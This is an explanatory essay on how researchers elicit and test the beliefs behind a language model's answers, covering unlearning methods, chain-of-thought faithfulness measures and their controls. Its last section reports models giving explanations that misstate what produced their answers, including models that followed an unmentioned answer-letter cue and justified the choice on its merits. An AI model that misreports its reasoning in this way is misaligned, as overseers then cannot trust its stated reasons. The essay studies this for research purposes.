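Every test also needs a comparison. Suppose OLMo gives the expected reply to 14 of the 20 wordings. That would be evidence of a belief if it did the same for only 4 of 20 wordings about snowy owls, but not if it did so for 13, because then it would be giving this sort of reply about northern birds in general. The sentences that FBBS returns for the koala and the sloth provide another comparison. OLMo wrote them only because the prompt required those answers, so they show how well a text does on the five tests when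 it was written just to fit a given answer. If the gyrfalcon sentence does no better, there is no reason to call it a belief.

The challenge test should count most, because scrutiny and debate separated implanted beliefs from pretence in Llama. The use and probe tests should count less, because the prompted models passed both on most of the false facts. It would also be wise to set the pass marks in advance, using propositions that are in little doubt, such as that koalas live in Australia and that they do not live in the Sahara. Otherwise it would be tempting to change the marks after seeing the results, particularly for a sentence that explains the mistake so neatly.

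OLMo could easily hold one of the two claims without the other. It might affirm in every setting that gyrfalcons live in the Middle East but show no sign, outside the original prompt, of believing that they match the sand. The first claim would then be a belief, and the second would be something OLMo added to get from the bird's range to the answer. If both claims passed the tests, OLMo would believe the whole sentence, though it might still have chosen the gyrfalcon because that was option C.

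## What happened when elicited beliefs were suppressed or reinforced

Niwa and colleagues trained the model to make the spurious beliefs they had elicited less likely and the true ones more likely, then measured whether it answered more questions correctly. They did not put the beliefs through tests like those above.

### Questions the models had already seen

The experiment used instruction-following versions of OLMo-7B, Pythia-6.9B and RedPajama-7B. The questions came from HotpotQA, OpenBookQA and SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The researchers searched the models' pretraining text and put a question in the training set only if both it and its answer appeared there in full. They split the rest randomly and evenly between a set for tuning the method and a set for the final evaluation. HotpotQA had about 70,000 training questions and 4,000 evaluation questions, SciQ had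 9,000 and 2,000, and OpenBookQA had 3,000 and 1,000.

They chose the training questions this way because they assumed that a model can unlearn only what it has encountered. They list this as a limitation, since it restricts which models and question sets they can combine. It also makes the training questions much easier than the others. On HotpotQA, the unmodified OLMo scores 93.1 per cent on the training questions and 42.9 per cent on the evaluation questions.

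The training errors are therefore unusual, because OLMo had seen the right answer and still gave a wrong one. This makes them suitable for studying false beliefs. Many of its errors on the evaluation questions probably occurred because it never learned the fact, and suppressing a false belief can't teach it that fact.

The correction used OLMo's training errors. The model made about 4,800 on HotpotQA, 500 on SciQ and 240 on OpenBookQA.

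### What the training changes

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a loss, which is a number that is high when the model finds the training text unlikely. Unlearning by *gradient ascent* adjusts them to increase it. Niwa and colleagues do both at once by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{b\,\in\,\text{spurious}}\left[L(y_{\text{wrong}}, b \mid x)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{b\,\in\,\text{true}}\left[L(y_{\text{right}}, b \mid x)\right]$$

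where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The first term raises the loss on the spurious beliefs together with the wrong answers. The second lowers the loss on the true beliefs together with the right answers. The researchers set β, the weight of the second term, to 0.5 after also trying 0.1 and 1.

If $L$ is the usual loss for language models, the negative log-probability of the text, it has two parts:

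$$L(y, b \mid x) = -\log P(b \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x, b)$$

These are the forward and backward terms of the FBBS objective with the sign reversed, so for a wrong answer, training pushes the model away from the text that the search was designed to find.

Because the loss covers both the belief and the answer, it can rise without any change in the belief. In the invented example used earlier, the gyrfalcon sentence has a probability of 0.02 and "gyrfalcon" has a probability of 0.60 after it, so the loss is −ln(0.02 × 0.60) = 4.42. Making the sentence ten times less likely raises the loss to 6.73, but so does keeping the sentence at 0.02 and making "gyrfalcon" ten times less likely after it. In the second case, OLMo would be as likely as before to write that gyrfalcons blend into Saharan sand, and would only have learned not to conclude "gyrfalcon" from it. Training probably changes both probabilities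 in practice, though the objective doesn't require it.

After the training, the models again answered from the question alone. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly.

### Accuracy on new questions

Niwa and colleagues compared their method with two others that use the same objective on different text. One acts on the answers alone, making the wrong answer less likely and the right one more likely. The other suppresses the training sentences that seem to have influenced the wrong answer most, and reinforces the supporting facts that come with the question sets. To find the influential sentences, the researchers mainly used UnTrac-Inv, which makes the model unlearn a test question and then measures how the model's loss on each training sentence changes.

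These are the percentages of evaluation questions that each model answered correctly:

| Questions | Model | Unmodified | Answers only | Attributed examples | Elicited beliefs | Gain over unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | OLMo | 42.9 | 39.6 | 42.9 | 46.2 | 3.3 |
| HotpotQA | Pythia | 34.3 | 31.4 | 33.5 | 38.5 | 4.2 |
| HotpotQA | RedPajama | 36.5 | 34.1 | 35.6 | 38.5 | 2.0 |
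| SciQ | OLMo | 68.9 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 71.4 | 2.5 |
| SciQ | Pythia | 57.3 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 60.2 | 2.9 |
| SciQ | RedPajama | 48.6 | 44.2 | 47.8 | 52.6 | 4.0 |
| OpenBookQA | OLMo | 71.7 | 65.8 | 69.6 | 75.4 | 3.7 |
| OpenBookQA | Pythia | 63.5 | 59.3 | 63.8 | 66.0 | 2.5 |
| OpenBookQA | RedPajama | 64.5 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 68.2 | 3.7 |

The headline result is a gain of up to 9.6 points for OLMo on unseen questions. This figure compares the elicited-belief method with the answer-only method on OpenBookQA, where training on answers had lowered OLMo's accuracy from 71.7 to 65.8 per cent. More than half of the gain therefore comes from the answer-only method's drop in accuracy. Compared with the unmodified model, the elicited-belief method gains 3.7 points here and between 2.0 and 4.2 points across the nine rows.

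These gains are modest but consistent. Pythia's 2.5-point gain on OpenBookQA is about 25 of the 1,000 questions, so some of it could be luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for gains in all nine rows, even though the rows are not fully independent. Niwa and colleagues also corrected a model with one question set and evaluated it on another, and found no loss of accuracy.

After the training, OLMo correctly answered 86.6 per cent of the HotpotQA training questions it had previously got wrong, but it missed 3.9 per cent of those it had previously got right. Because it had started with so many correct answers, the training fixed about 4,200 answers and spoiled about 2,500. Overall performance did not suffer, as the researchers say, but the correction was less selective than that suggests. Training on answers alone fixed more errors, about 4,500, but spoiled about 4,000 correct answers.

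The OpenBookQA gain is surprisingly large for the amount of material. After training based on about 240 errors, OLMo answered 37 more of the 1,000 evaluation questions correctly. Some of those questions may depend on the same false beliefs as the training errors. Niwa and colleagues suggest, with a question mark on their poster, that the model picks up an abstract pattern of "what to forget". If they are right, the gain is weaker evidence that the model held the individual beliefs, because it could have learned which kinds of statement to avoid from sentences it never believed.

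### New beliefs or new sentences

The researchers also examined whether the spurious beliefs came straight from the original training text. They measured how much of each belief appeared in that text as *n-grams*, or runs of consecutive tokens. The overlap was between 20 and 32 per cent, depending on the model and the question set. For comparison, they had GPT-4 and Claude 3 paraphrase the attributed training examples, and these paraphrases overlapped by about 56 to 80 per cent.

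Niwa and colleagues conclude that most of the beliefs are newly formed rather than memorised. The low overlap is good evidence that FBBS does not simply retrieve memorised sentences. But the overlap would also be low if OLMo composed the sentences on demand to fill the blank in the prompt. The invented sentence about koalas having dusty fur that hides them in the Sahara would presumably score low too, but that would not show that OLMo had formed such a belief.

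The paraphrases were always likely to score higher because each one rewords a sentence from the training text and keeps many of its names and technical terms. An elicited belief has to connect a particular question to a particular wrong answer, and few existing sentences do that.

N-gram overlap also measures shared wording, so it can miss a shared proposition. For example, OLMo could have got the idea of a well-camouflaged desert falcon from a web page about falconers in the Gulf flying pale gyrfalcons over the dunes, even if the elicited sentence shares almost no n-grams with that page. Low overlap therefore doesn't show that the proposition is new, let alone that the model formed it before reading the prompt.

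A more useful comparison would be with the sentences FBBS returns for answers the model never gave. If the koala and sloth sentences also had an overlap of about 25 per cent, the low figure would be typical of text written for the blank. If the gyrfalcon sentence's overlap clearly differed from theirs, the difference would at least need a separate explanation.

The final version of the paper adds human ratings of the beliefs, which the first version left to future work. Raters scored 300 of OLMo's beliefs, half of them true and half spurious, from 0 to 3 for consistency, correctness, conciseness and completeness. The true beliefs averaged at least 2.3. The spurious beliefs scored less than half as high as the true ones for correctness.

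These ratings suggest that the researchers were mostly right about which texts contained errors. They don't help much in deciding what OLMo believes, because a text that leads to a wrong answer will usually contain a mistake, whether the model believes it or just made it up for that text. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings also applies here.

### Why accuracy rose

The loss includes the answers, but training on them probably doesn't explain the gains by itself. Training on answers alone lowered accuracy on the evaluation questions in all nine cases, by 2.3 to 6.9 points. Niwa and colleagues think answer-only training fits the model too closely to the individual training questions, and they cite earlier work in which explanations made learning more efficient.

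This reply shows that the added text helped, but the text could have helped without being a belief. A pupil who guessed an answer may learn more from a written correction than from a red cross, even if the correction addresses a misunderstanding the pupil never had. The added text might also help just by making the training text longer. Answer-only training concentrates its whole effect on the few tokens in a typical answer, and a longer text might spread the effect out and do less damage.

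The gains may also come from the reinforced beliefs. Teaching a model that horned vipers have sand-coloured scales could help it with elementary science even if the training removes no false beliefs. None of the three values that the researchers tried for β turns this reinforcement off, so the gains in the table combine the effects of suppressing false statements and teaching true ones.

The method based on attributed examples offers a partial check, since it also reinforced correct facts but seldom helped. The researchers tried five attribution methods with three models and three question sets, and only four of the 45 results were better than the unmodified model, by at most 0.6 points. So reinforcing true statements is not enough when the training also suppresses the wrong material. However, this method suppressed other true sentences, such as the one about deserts containing very little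 food, which may have cancelled out the benefit.

This is also the closest the experiment comes to suppressing sentences unrelated to the error. The poor results suggest that the choice of sentence matters. However, the attributed sentences differed from the elicited beliefs in several ways at once: they were true, the model had not written them, and it may have needed them for other questions. The researchers argue that limiting attribution to the question sets' own supporting facts did not put it at a disadvantage, because those facts are highly relevant. But the facts are also correct, which makes them an unlikely source of a false belief.

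The comparison of search methods is a better test of elicitation, because it keeps the training the same and changes only where the beliefs come from. Niwa and colleagues compared four sources:

- FBBS;
- a forward-only search, which ignores whether the text leads to the answer;
- a backward-only search, which ignores whether the text is a natural continuation of the question;
- a post-hoc explanation from a model that sees the question and the answer and has to supply the information connecting them.

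FBBS gave the highest overall accuracy on both the training and evaluation questions of HotpotQA. Post-hoc explanations sometimes corrected more of the original errors but did worse overall, which supports keeping the answer out of the model's input while it writes explanations. The answer-only method similarly fixed the most errors in OLMo's HotpotQA training set but did badly on new questions.

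The differences between the methods seem to be small. The researchers chart the results without printing the values, and on their poster the axis for the evaluation questions runs only from 44 to 47 per cent. Of the three models, only OLMo scored in this range on HotpotQA. Training on FBBS beliefs raised its score from 42.9 to 46.2 per cent. If all four results fall within the axis range, even the weakest method improved OLMo by more than one percentage point and came within about two points of FBBS.

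That would be awkward for the claim that the gains come from finding the right belief. Forward-only search, like ordinary beam search, would write the same sentence whichever answer followed, so the supposed spurious belief and the supposed true belief for a question would be identical. Writing $b$ for this shared sentence, the training objective for the question becomes

$$-(1-\beta)\log P(b \mid x) - \log P(y_{\text{wrong}} \mid x, b) + \beta \log P(y_{\text{right}} \mid x, b)$$

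With β at 0.5, the training suppresses the shared sentence at half strength and teaches the model to prefer the right answer after it, but it no longer suppresses a belief specific to the error. If OLMo still improved, some of the gain must come from something other than identifying the belief behind each wrong answer. The gain that depends on FBBS would be its lead over forward-only search, probably no more than two of the 3.3 points.

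Using more beliefs per question made little difference. Niwa and colleagues tried the top 1, 4, 8 and 16, and accuracy generally levelled off at one to four. They take this to mean that the top-ranked belief already captures the most important information and that further ones add noise. It could equally mean that the next few beliefs reworded the first. If an error came from several separate beliefs, suppressing more of them should have helped, unless the search failed to find them.

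The accuracy gains would be stronger evidence about beliefs if Niwa and colleagues had also asked the corrected model about the suppressed proposition. OLMo may have stopped answering "gyrfalcon" while still affirming that the bird is common in the Middle East. Comparing its replies to a few differently worded questions before and after training would take very little computation.

The other check is to repeat the training with text that cannot be the belief behind the error, such as a false statement about another subject or the elicited belief with its words shuffled. If accuracy rose just as much, the content of the elicited beliefs would not explain the gains. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui later worked with Mitsuhashi, Morio and others on controls of this kind for a related measure. In *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, they found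 that unlearning irrelevant or word-shuffled content also had substantial effects.

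## Removing a stated belief to see whether the answer changes

If OLMo chose the gyrfalcon because it believes gyrfalcons are common in the Middle East, removing that proposition from its parameters should change the answer. Researchers can test this by making OLMo unlearn the proposition and then asking it the camouflage question again, with no explanation in the prompt. If OLMo picks another animal, the proposition may have been a used belief, provided the unlearning did not just damage the model.

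### Altering the text or altering the model

Earlier tests altered the explanation rather than the model's parameters. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) had a model write a chain of thought. They then cut the chain short, inserted a mistake, reworded part of it, or replaced it with meaningless symbols, and asked for an answer based on the changed version. If the answer depends on the chain, rewording should make no difference, while the other three changes should often lead to a new answer. These tests measure *contextual faithfulness*, which is whether the answer changes when someone alters the explanation in the prompt.

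In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests can mislead. In one example, LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, was asked whether the rapper Eminem would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It wrote that he is a skilled rapper but not necessarily good at maths. A second model changed this to say that he is a talented mathematician but not necessarily good at rapping. If LLaMA still answers no, it may have ignored its written reasoning all along, or it may have recalled who Eminem is and disregarded the mistake. If it switches to yes, it may only be following the prompt.

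Contextual tests suit FBBS even less, because the gyrfalcon sentence was not in the prompt when OLMo answered. Altering the sentence would show how OLMo reacts to reading it, which is very similar to what the backward score already measures. Tutek and colleagues instead measure *parametric faithfulness* by using unlearning to remove the explanation's content from the model's parameters and checking whether the answer changes.

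### Unlearning one sentence at a time

Tutek and colleagues tested four open models on four sets of multiple-choice questions, including OpenBookQA. Their procedure works like this:

1. The model answers each question twice, once directly and once after writing a chain of thought. The researchers keep only the questions on which the two answers agree, because otherwise the chain can hardly describe the reasoning behind the direct answer.
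2. A program splits the chain into sentences. There are about eight per question in OpenBookQA.
3. The researchers take a fresh copy of the model for each sentence and unlearn that sentence alone. They target only its nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers, since unlearning every word tended to stop the model from writing out its reasoning at all.
4. They check that the sentence has become less likely and that the model still works.
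5. They ask the question again and have the model answer directly.

For the third step they use *negative preference optimization* (NPO), a gentler relative of gradient ascent. It minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\rho^{\beta}\right), \qquad \rho=\frac{P_{\text{new}}(r)}{P_{\text{old}}(r)}$$

where $\rho$ compares the probability of the sentence $r$ under the changed model with its probability under the original. Differentiating this shows that each update is a gradient ascent update multiplied by $2\rho^{\beta}/(1+\rho^{\beta})$. The factor is 1 at the start. With β at 0.1, the value used here, it falls to 0.77 once the sentence is a hundred times less likely, and to 0.18 once it is ten billion times less likely. The updates therefore weaken as the sentence fades, which limits the damage. A second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions close to the original on four sentences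 from other chains.

The fourth step uses two checks. *Efficacy* is the relative fall in the sentence's probability:

$$E = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(r) - P_{\text{new}}(r)}{P_{\text{old}}(r)}$$

*Specificity* is the share of 20 other questions from the same set that the model still answers the same way. For LLaMA-3-8B on OpenBookQA, efficacy averaged 44.1 per cent and specificity 97.7 per cent. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.9 to 63.8 per cent.

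It is hard to tell how much unlearning an efficacy of 44.1 per cent represents, because it depends on how the probabilities were adjusted for length. Tutek and colleagues say that they make this adjustment, but their published formula divides each probability by the number of tokens, which cancels out in the ratio. Under that formula, the sentence as a whole became a little over half as likely as before. If their program averages over the tokens instead, each token became a little over half as likely, and a 20-token sentence became roughly 100,000 times less likely. In either case, the model can still produce the sentence. The researchers did not want to make that impossible, because doing so would probably harm the model's fluency.

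### How often the answers changed

Tutek and colleagues report two measures. The hard measure applies to a whole chain and is 1 if unlearning any of its sentences changes the model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The soft measure applies to one sentence and is the amount of probability that the original answer $y$ loses:

$$\text{soft}(r) = P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) - P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)$$

If unlearning the sentence about the Middle East lowered the probability of "gyrfalcon" from 0.90 to 0.60, the soft measure would be 0.30, though the answer would stay the same.

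For LLaMA-3-8B on OpenBookQA, unlearning changed the answer on 44 per cent of the questions, while putting a mistake into the chain of thought changed it on only 18 per cent. Unlearning changed more answers in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Tutek and colleagues conclude that contextual tests, such as putting in a mistake, may underestimate how faithful chains of thought are.

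The percentages depend heavily on how strongly the researchers unlearn. They tried several learning rates, which set the size of each update, on 30 OpenBookQA questions with LLaMA-3-8B:

| Learning rate | Efficacy | Specificity | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.6% | 97.4% | 3.3% |
| 0.000005 | 15.2% | 97.5% | 16.7% |
| 0.00001 | 37.0% | 97.2% | 43.3% |
| 0.00003 | 68.0% | 87.6% | 73.3% |

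In the first three rows, more and more answers change while specificity stays the same, which supports the researchers' view that the unlearned content mattered to those answers. But the last column can't be the proportion of faithful chains, because the chains are the same in every row. Tutek and colleagues chose the setting with the highest efficacy that kept specificity at about 95 per cent or more, and a stricter or looser limit would have given a different result.

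Side effects can also add up over a chain, even when specificity is high. At 97.7 per cent specificity, unlearning a sentence changes the answer to an unrelated question 2.3 per cent of the time. Under the hard measure, each chain's answer has about eight chances to change, one per sentence. If these chances were independent, side effects alone would change 1 − 0.977⁸, or 17 per cent, of the answers.

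Tutek and colleagues also compared their soft measure with human judgement. Fifteen students rated 100 sentences from the chains, on a scale of 1 to 5, for how well each supported the model's answer. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.15 with the soft measure, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation rose to 0.27 when sentences whose unlearning had made the answer more likely were excluded. The researchers take the low correlation as evidence that faithful sentences are often not the plausible ones. Noise in the soft measure would also lower the correlation, so it may understate how well the students judged the sentences.

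### How the two kinds of faithfulness are related

Contextual and parametric tests can give different results for the same explanations. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) ran both on chains of thought that did not mention a hint in the prompt. The contextual test replaced the whole chain with three dots. Llama-3.2-3B did well on the parametric test, which used unlearning and rated at least half of the model's chains faithful in every setting. Gemma 3 4B did badly on that test but comparatively well on the contextual one, so which model's explanations appear more faithful depends on the test.

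In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (May 2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues had three open models write several chains of thought for each question from OpenBookQA and from LogiQA, a set of logic questions. They scored the chains on one measure of faithfulness, trained each model to prefer the highest-scoring ones, and then tested it on the other measures. Their parametric measure was the share of a chain's sentences that change the answer when the model unlearns them.

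Training for a contextual measure raised the parametric score in 40 of 48 cases. Training for the parametric score raised the contextual scores in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. The gains were small. The best contextual training on OpenBookQA used the test that replaces the chain with meaningless symbols. It raised the share of sentences that mattered by four percentage points, about five sixths of the gain from training for that share directly.

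The two kinds of faithfulness seem to have something in common, but neither can replace the other. Even the contextual measures sometimes conflicted with each other. When models were trained to change their answers after an inserted mistake, their scores on the rewording test fell in 8 of 12 cases, possibly because they had become more sensitive to changes of any kind. Sun and colleagues do not claim that their experiment validates any of the measures. A model could raise its parametric score by writing sentences that the answer depends on, or sentences whose unlearning happens to do more damage.

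### Unlearning the wrong sentence

Mitsuhashi and colleagues measured that damage in their control study, published in July 2026. They repeated Tutek and colleagues' experiment with three LLaMA models, and also ran it with two kinds of sentence that should not matter. One was an irrelevant sentence of similar length from another question's chain, with as few words in common with the real sentence as possible. The other was the real sentence with its words shuffled. These are the percentages of answers that changed, averaged over four question sets:

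| Model | Real sentence | Irrelevant sentence | Shuffled sentence | Real minus irrelevant | Real minus shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B | 67.6 | 45.6 | 51.0 | 22.0 | 16.6 |
| LLaMA 8B | 36.3 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 14.2 | 11.6 |
| LLaMA 70B | 22.8 | 20.9 | 20.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The last figure comes from unrounded averages. For the 8B model, irrelevant sentences changed 61 per cent as many answers as the real sentences did, and shuffled sentences 68 per cent. On OpenBookQA alone, irrelevant sentences changed 23.9 per cent of the answers, somewhat more than the 17 per cent estimated above from specificity. Both controls also changed more answers when the chain was longer, as expected if each extra sentence adds a chance of a side effect.

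In one example, the question is which object refracts light, and the model correctly picks eyeglasses over mirrors, a silver bowl and television sets. The third sentence of its chain states that eyeglasses are a great example of an object that refracts light. Unlearning this sentence changed the answer, but so did unlearning a sentence from another question about how some objects take years or decades to decompose.

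The real sentence in this example also contains the answer. Unlearning it makes the word "eyeglasses" less likely after the question, so the model's answer could change without any loss of information about light. The gyrfalcon sentence has the same problem, since its first word is OLMo's answer.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues considered whether unlearning the irrelevant sentences might have accidentally erased the real ones. This seems unlikely, because it lowered the probability of a real sentence only about a ninth as much as unlearning that sentence itself did. Specificity also mostly stayed above 95 per cent. A model can evidently pass both checks and still change its answer for reasons unrelated to the sentence's content.

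For the 70B model, the real sentences changed hardly any more answers than the controls. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, irrelevant sentences changed more answers than real ones (29.7 per cent against 25.0). The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that larger models have more detours, meaning other routes to the same answer. A large model might get to "eyeglasses" from the definition of refraction, from what it knows about lenses, or from similar questions in its training data, so losing one route would make little difference.

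They also used the learning rate chosen for the 8B model, which may not suit a model almost nine times as large. But if the unlearning had been too weak, the irrelevant sentences should have lost their effect too. Instead, they changed nearly as many answers as in the 8B model. If the detour explanation is right, this kind of test will often miss the beliefs a large model uses.

The differences in the table are only rough estimates of how many answers depended on a sentence's content. Mitsuhashi and colleagues point out that some sentences change the parameters more than others, even when they are the same length. A model might also work out the original meaning of a shuffled sentence, and unlearning it would then remove some of the content the control was supposed to preserve.

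Subtraction also relies on an assumption about how the two effects combine. Suppose that side effects change 22.1 per cent of the 8B model's answers whatever the sentence, and that losing the content changes a share $s$ of the remaining answers. Then

$$1 - (1 - 0.221)(1 - s) = 0.363$$

which gives $s$ = 18.2 per cent, compared with 14.2 by subtraction. The true figure could be higher or lower, because an answer that the model was unsure of is probably easier to change in either way. The same correction should apply to the results of Tutek and colleagues, who describe their hard measure as a lower bound on faithfulness. It may miss faithful chains, as they explain, but it evidently also counts many that changed only through side effects.

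### When the proposition survives in other words

Unlearning can also fail to remove the proposition. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to forget that an author named Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English. (By "beliefs" they mean the outputs a model is most confident in, not propositions it holds true.) They used NPO, the method that Tutek and colleagues use in a modified form. The probability score for the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but when they asked which language she writes in, the model still replied, "She mainly writes in English."

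Li and colleagues call this the *squeezing effect*. The probabilities of all replies add up to 1, so lowering one raises others, and the replies that gain are often paraphrases. Suppose that OLMo assigns a probability of 0.50 to one wording of the claim about gyrfalcons, 0.30 to a paraphrase and 0.20 to everything else. If unlearning cuts the first wording to 0.05 and the other replies share the lost 0.45 in proportion to their original probabilities, the paraphrase rises to 0.57. Efficacy would be 90 per cent, but the total probability of the claim would fall only from 0.80 to 0.62.

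This error works in the opposite direction to the side effects. If OLMo still holds the belief in another wording, it may keep answering "gyrfalcon" even though the belief produced that answer. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. In Tutek and colleagues' experiment, the unlearning often did more than suppress one wording. Among the cases where LLaMA-3-8B's answer on OpenBookQA had changed both with and without a chain of thought, another model judged that the new chain argued for a different answer 80 per cent of the time. Because the answer had changed in all of these cases, they don't show how often a paraphrase kept it the same.

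To counter the squeezing effect, Li and colleagues sampled the replies the model was most confident in and unlearned those too. This lowered the probability of the most likely alternatives as well as that of the target.

### A test for the gyrfalcon sentence

Niwa and colleagues trained on beliefs and answers together, for many questions at once. Testing whether OLMo used the gyrfalcon sentence would require unlearning that sentence alone. FBBS suits this kind of test well because OLMo gave its original answer without a chain of thought, so we don't have to assume that answers with and without one came from the same reasoning.

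The experiment could start from the 240 or so OpenBookQA training questions that OLMo got wrong. The researchers would first shuffle the answer options and drop any question on which OLMo no longer gives the same wrong answer. For each remaining question, they would take fresh copies of the model and unlearn one of the following from each:

| Text to unlearn | Example | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
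| The elicited belief | Gyrfalcons are common in the Middle East | |
| Twenty irrelevant beliefs, elicited for other questions | Metals conduct electricity | Damage from unlearning anything |
| Another fact about the same subject | Gyrfalcons eat other birds | Loss of knowledge about gyrfalcons in general |
| Five shuffled versions of the elicited belief | Middle the common gyrfalcons East in are | Loss of associations between words |
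| Three rival beliefs with nearly the same FBBS score | Gyrfalcons have sand-coloured feathers | Whether the search picked the right explanation |

The training should differ from earlier experiments in three ways. It should leave the word "gyrfalcon" out of the loss, because making that word less likely would directly make the answer less likely. It should present the sentence without the camouflage question before it, or OLMo might only learn not to write the sentence after that question. It should also cover several wordings of each belief, including the ones OLMo is most likely to produce once the first has been removed. The researchers should train on all the texts in the table in the same way, and stop when each has become less likely by the same factor.

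They would then check the unlearning with new questions about where gyrfalcons live. If OLMo still answers that the birds live in the Middle East, the belief is still there, and the trial can't show whether the camouflage answer depended on it. If OLMo can no longer identify a gyrfalcon as a bird, the unlearning has removed too much. They would ask the camouflage question again only after these checks, with no explanation in the prompt. They should record the drop in the probability of "gyrfalcon" as well as whether the answer changes, because a belief can contribute to an answer without deciding it.

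Each question can be judged separately because it has twenty irrelevant beliefs for comparison. If the elicited belief had no special effect, removing it would cause the largest of the 21 drops by chance in about 1 question in 21, or about 11 of the 240 questions. If this happened in 100 questions, FBBS would be finding something that the answers depend on.

The possible results would mean different things:

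- If unlearning the elicited belief lowers the probability of "gyrfalcon" much more than unlearning any of the other texts, that is strong evidence that it was a used belief and that FBBS found it.
- If the rivals have just as large an effect, OLMo may have relied on several beliefs at once. The search would have found one of them, but its score would be no guide to which mattered most.
- If a rival has a larger effect than the elicited belief, the search picked the wrong explanation. Should this happen often, the FBBS score mostly measures how natural a sentence sounds.
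- If the shuffled versions do as much as the elicited belief, the answer probably depended on an association between gyrfalcons and the Middle East, not on a proposition. The model might also have reconstructed the sentence, so the researchers would have to check whether it still affirms the claim after unlearning the shuffled words.
- If the other fact about gyrfalcons does as much, OLMo has lost some of its general knowledge of the bird, and the result says nothing about the Middle East in particular.
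- If even the irrelevant beliefs do as much, the answer was fragile and almost any change to the parameters would have altered it.

The last possibility is that unlearning any one of the beliefs has little effect on the answer. OLMo may have answered "gyrfalcon" for some other reason, or it may still be able to reach that answer through one belief when another is removed. The researchers could test for the second explanation by unlearning the elicited belief and its rivals together. If this makes "gyrfalcon" much less likely, and unlearning the same number of irrelevant beliefs together doesn't, the beliefs were substituting for each other.

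The experiment would take about three days at the speed Tutek and colleagues achieved. Using one or two graphics cards, they took a little under 18 hours on average to unlearn and test about 1,750 sentences, or 36 seconds each. The experiment needs 7,200 runs, one for each of the 30 texts in the table on each of 240 questions. Covering several wordings of each belief would take longer.

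## When an explanation misreports what produced the answer

The gyrfalcon sentence may have played no part in producing the answer, even if it is fluent and relevant and OLMo believes it.

At least four things could go wrong. The details in this table are invented:

| What happened | Example | What FBBS would probably return |
|---|---|---|
| The model settled on its answer before it wrote any reason | "Gyrfalcon" was already the likeliest answer straight after the question | A sentence about the bird's range |
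| A cue in the prompt drove the answer | The prompt mentioned that a professor favours the gyrfalcon | A sentence about the bird's range |
| No proposition was involved | OLMo tends to choose option C, or links the words "falcon" and "desert" | A sentence about the bird's plumage |
| The explanation is true of the model but leaves out a decisive part | OLMo believes that gyrfalcons match the sand, and knows nothing about horned vipers | The belief about gyrfalcons, with no mention of vipers |

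FBBS always returns a proposition because it prompts the model for a fact. In the last row, the proposition is even a belief that OLMo used. But OLMo also had to reject the viper, and it did so because it lacked a belief. A sentence about gyrfalcons can't reveal that missing belief.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

OLMo answered the camouflage question directly, so its explanation came after the answer. Even when a model reasons at length before answering, its answer can be settled early. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer immediately. This produced a series of answers for each question, starting with the one the model gives without any reasoning.

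In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the answer changed on only 32 per cent of questions. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. The results varied greatly between tasks (these figures ignore changes that lasted only a few sentences):

| Task | Answer never changed | Average tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 98.8% | 856 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 867 |
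| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 107 |
| Maths problems with a numerical answer | 23.5% | 1,193 |

The paper's title therefore fits tool choice very well but maths rather badly, since reasoning changed the answer to about three quarters of the maths problems. Datta and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations to predict whether its current answer would be its last. Stopping the reasoning when the classifier predicted this saved about 500 tokens per question and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. They did not test very large models.

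An explanation can be true even if the model reached its answer before writing it. A person who knows the capital of France can answer at once and give the right reason afterwards. Likewise, a belief about the gyrfalcon's range might have led OLMo to choose it immediately. The experiment shows only that writing the later text didn't produce the answer.

Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, found a clearer mismatch. They trained five models to imitate simple classifiers. One classifier multiplied eight numbers by fixed weights, added the results and output 1 if the total was positive and 0 otherwise. The models produced answers and explanations in separate runs, so neither could influence the other.

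Phi-4, a Microsoft model, worked through the sum in its explanations and reached the right result every time. Its direct answers were right only 47 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The explanations described a correct calculation that the model evidently had not carried out when it answered. When Phi-4 first wrote down the main intermediate results and then used them for both the answer and the explanation, the two agreed 99.5 per cent of the time.

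FBBS would not reveal a mismatch like this because its prompt fixes the answer. One simple check is to let OLMo fill the blank and then answer freely. If it then usually chose the horned viper, the facts it recalls in words would lead to a different answer from the one it gives directly, so the direct answer would probably have some other source.

### Cues that go unmentioned

The best-known evidence that explanations can omit a cause of the answer comes from experiments that plant one in the prompt. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts with worked examples in which the right option always had the same letter. As *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* recounts, the models often picked that letter, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning and justified the chosen option on its merits, even when it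 was wrong. This also shows that an answer can be driven by an option's position, which is not a belief about the subject of the question.

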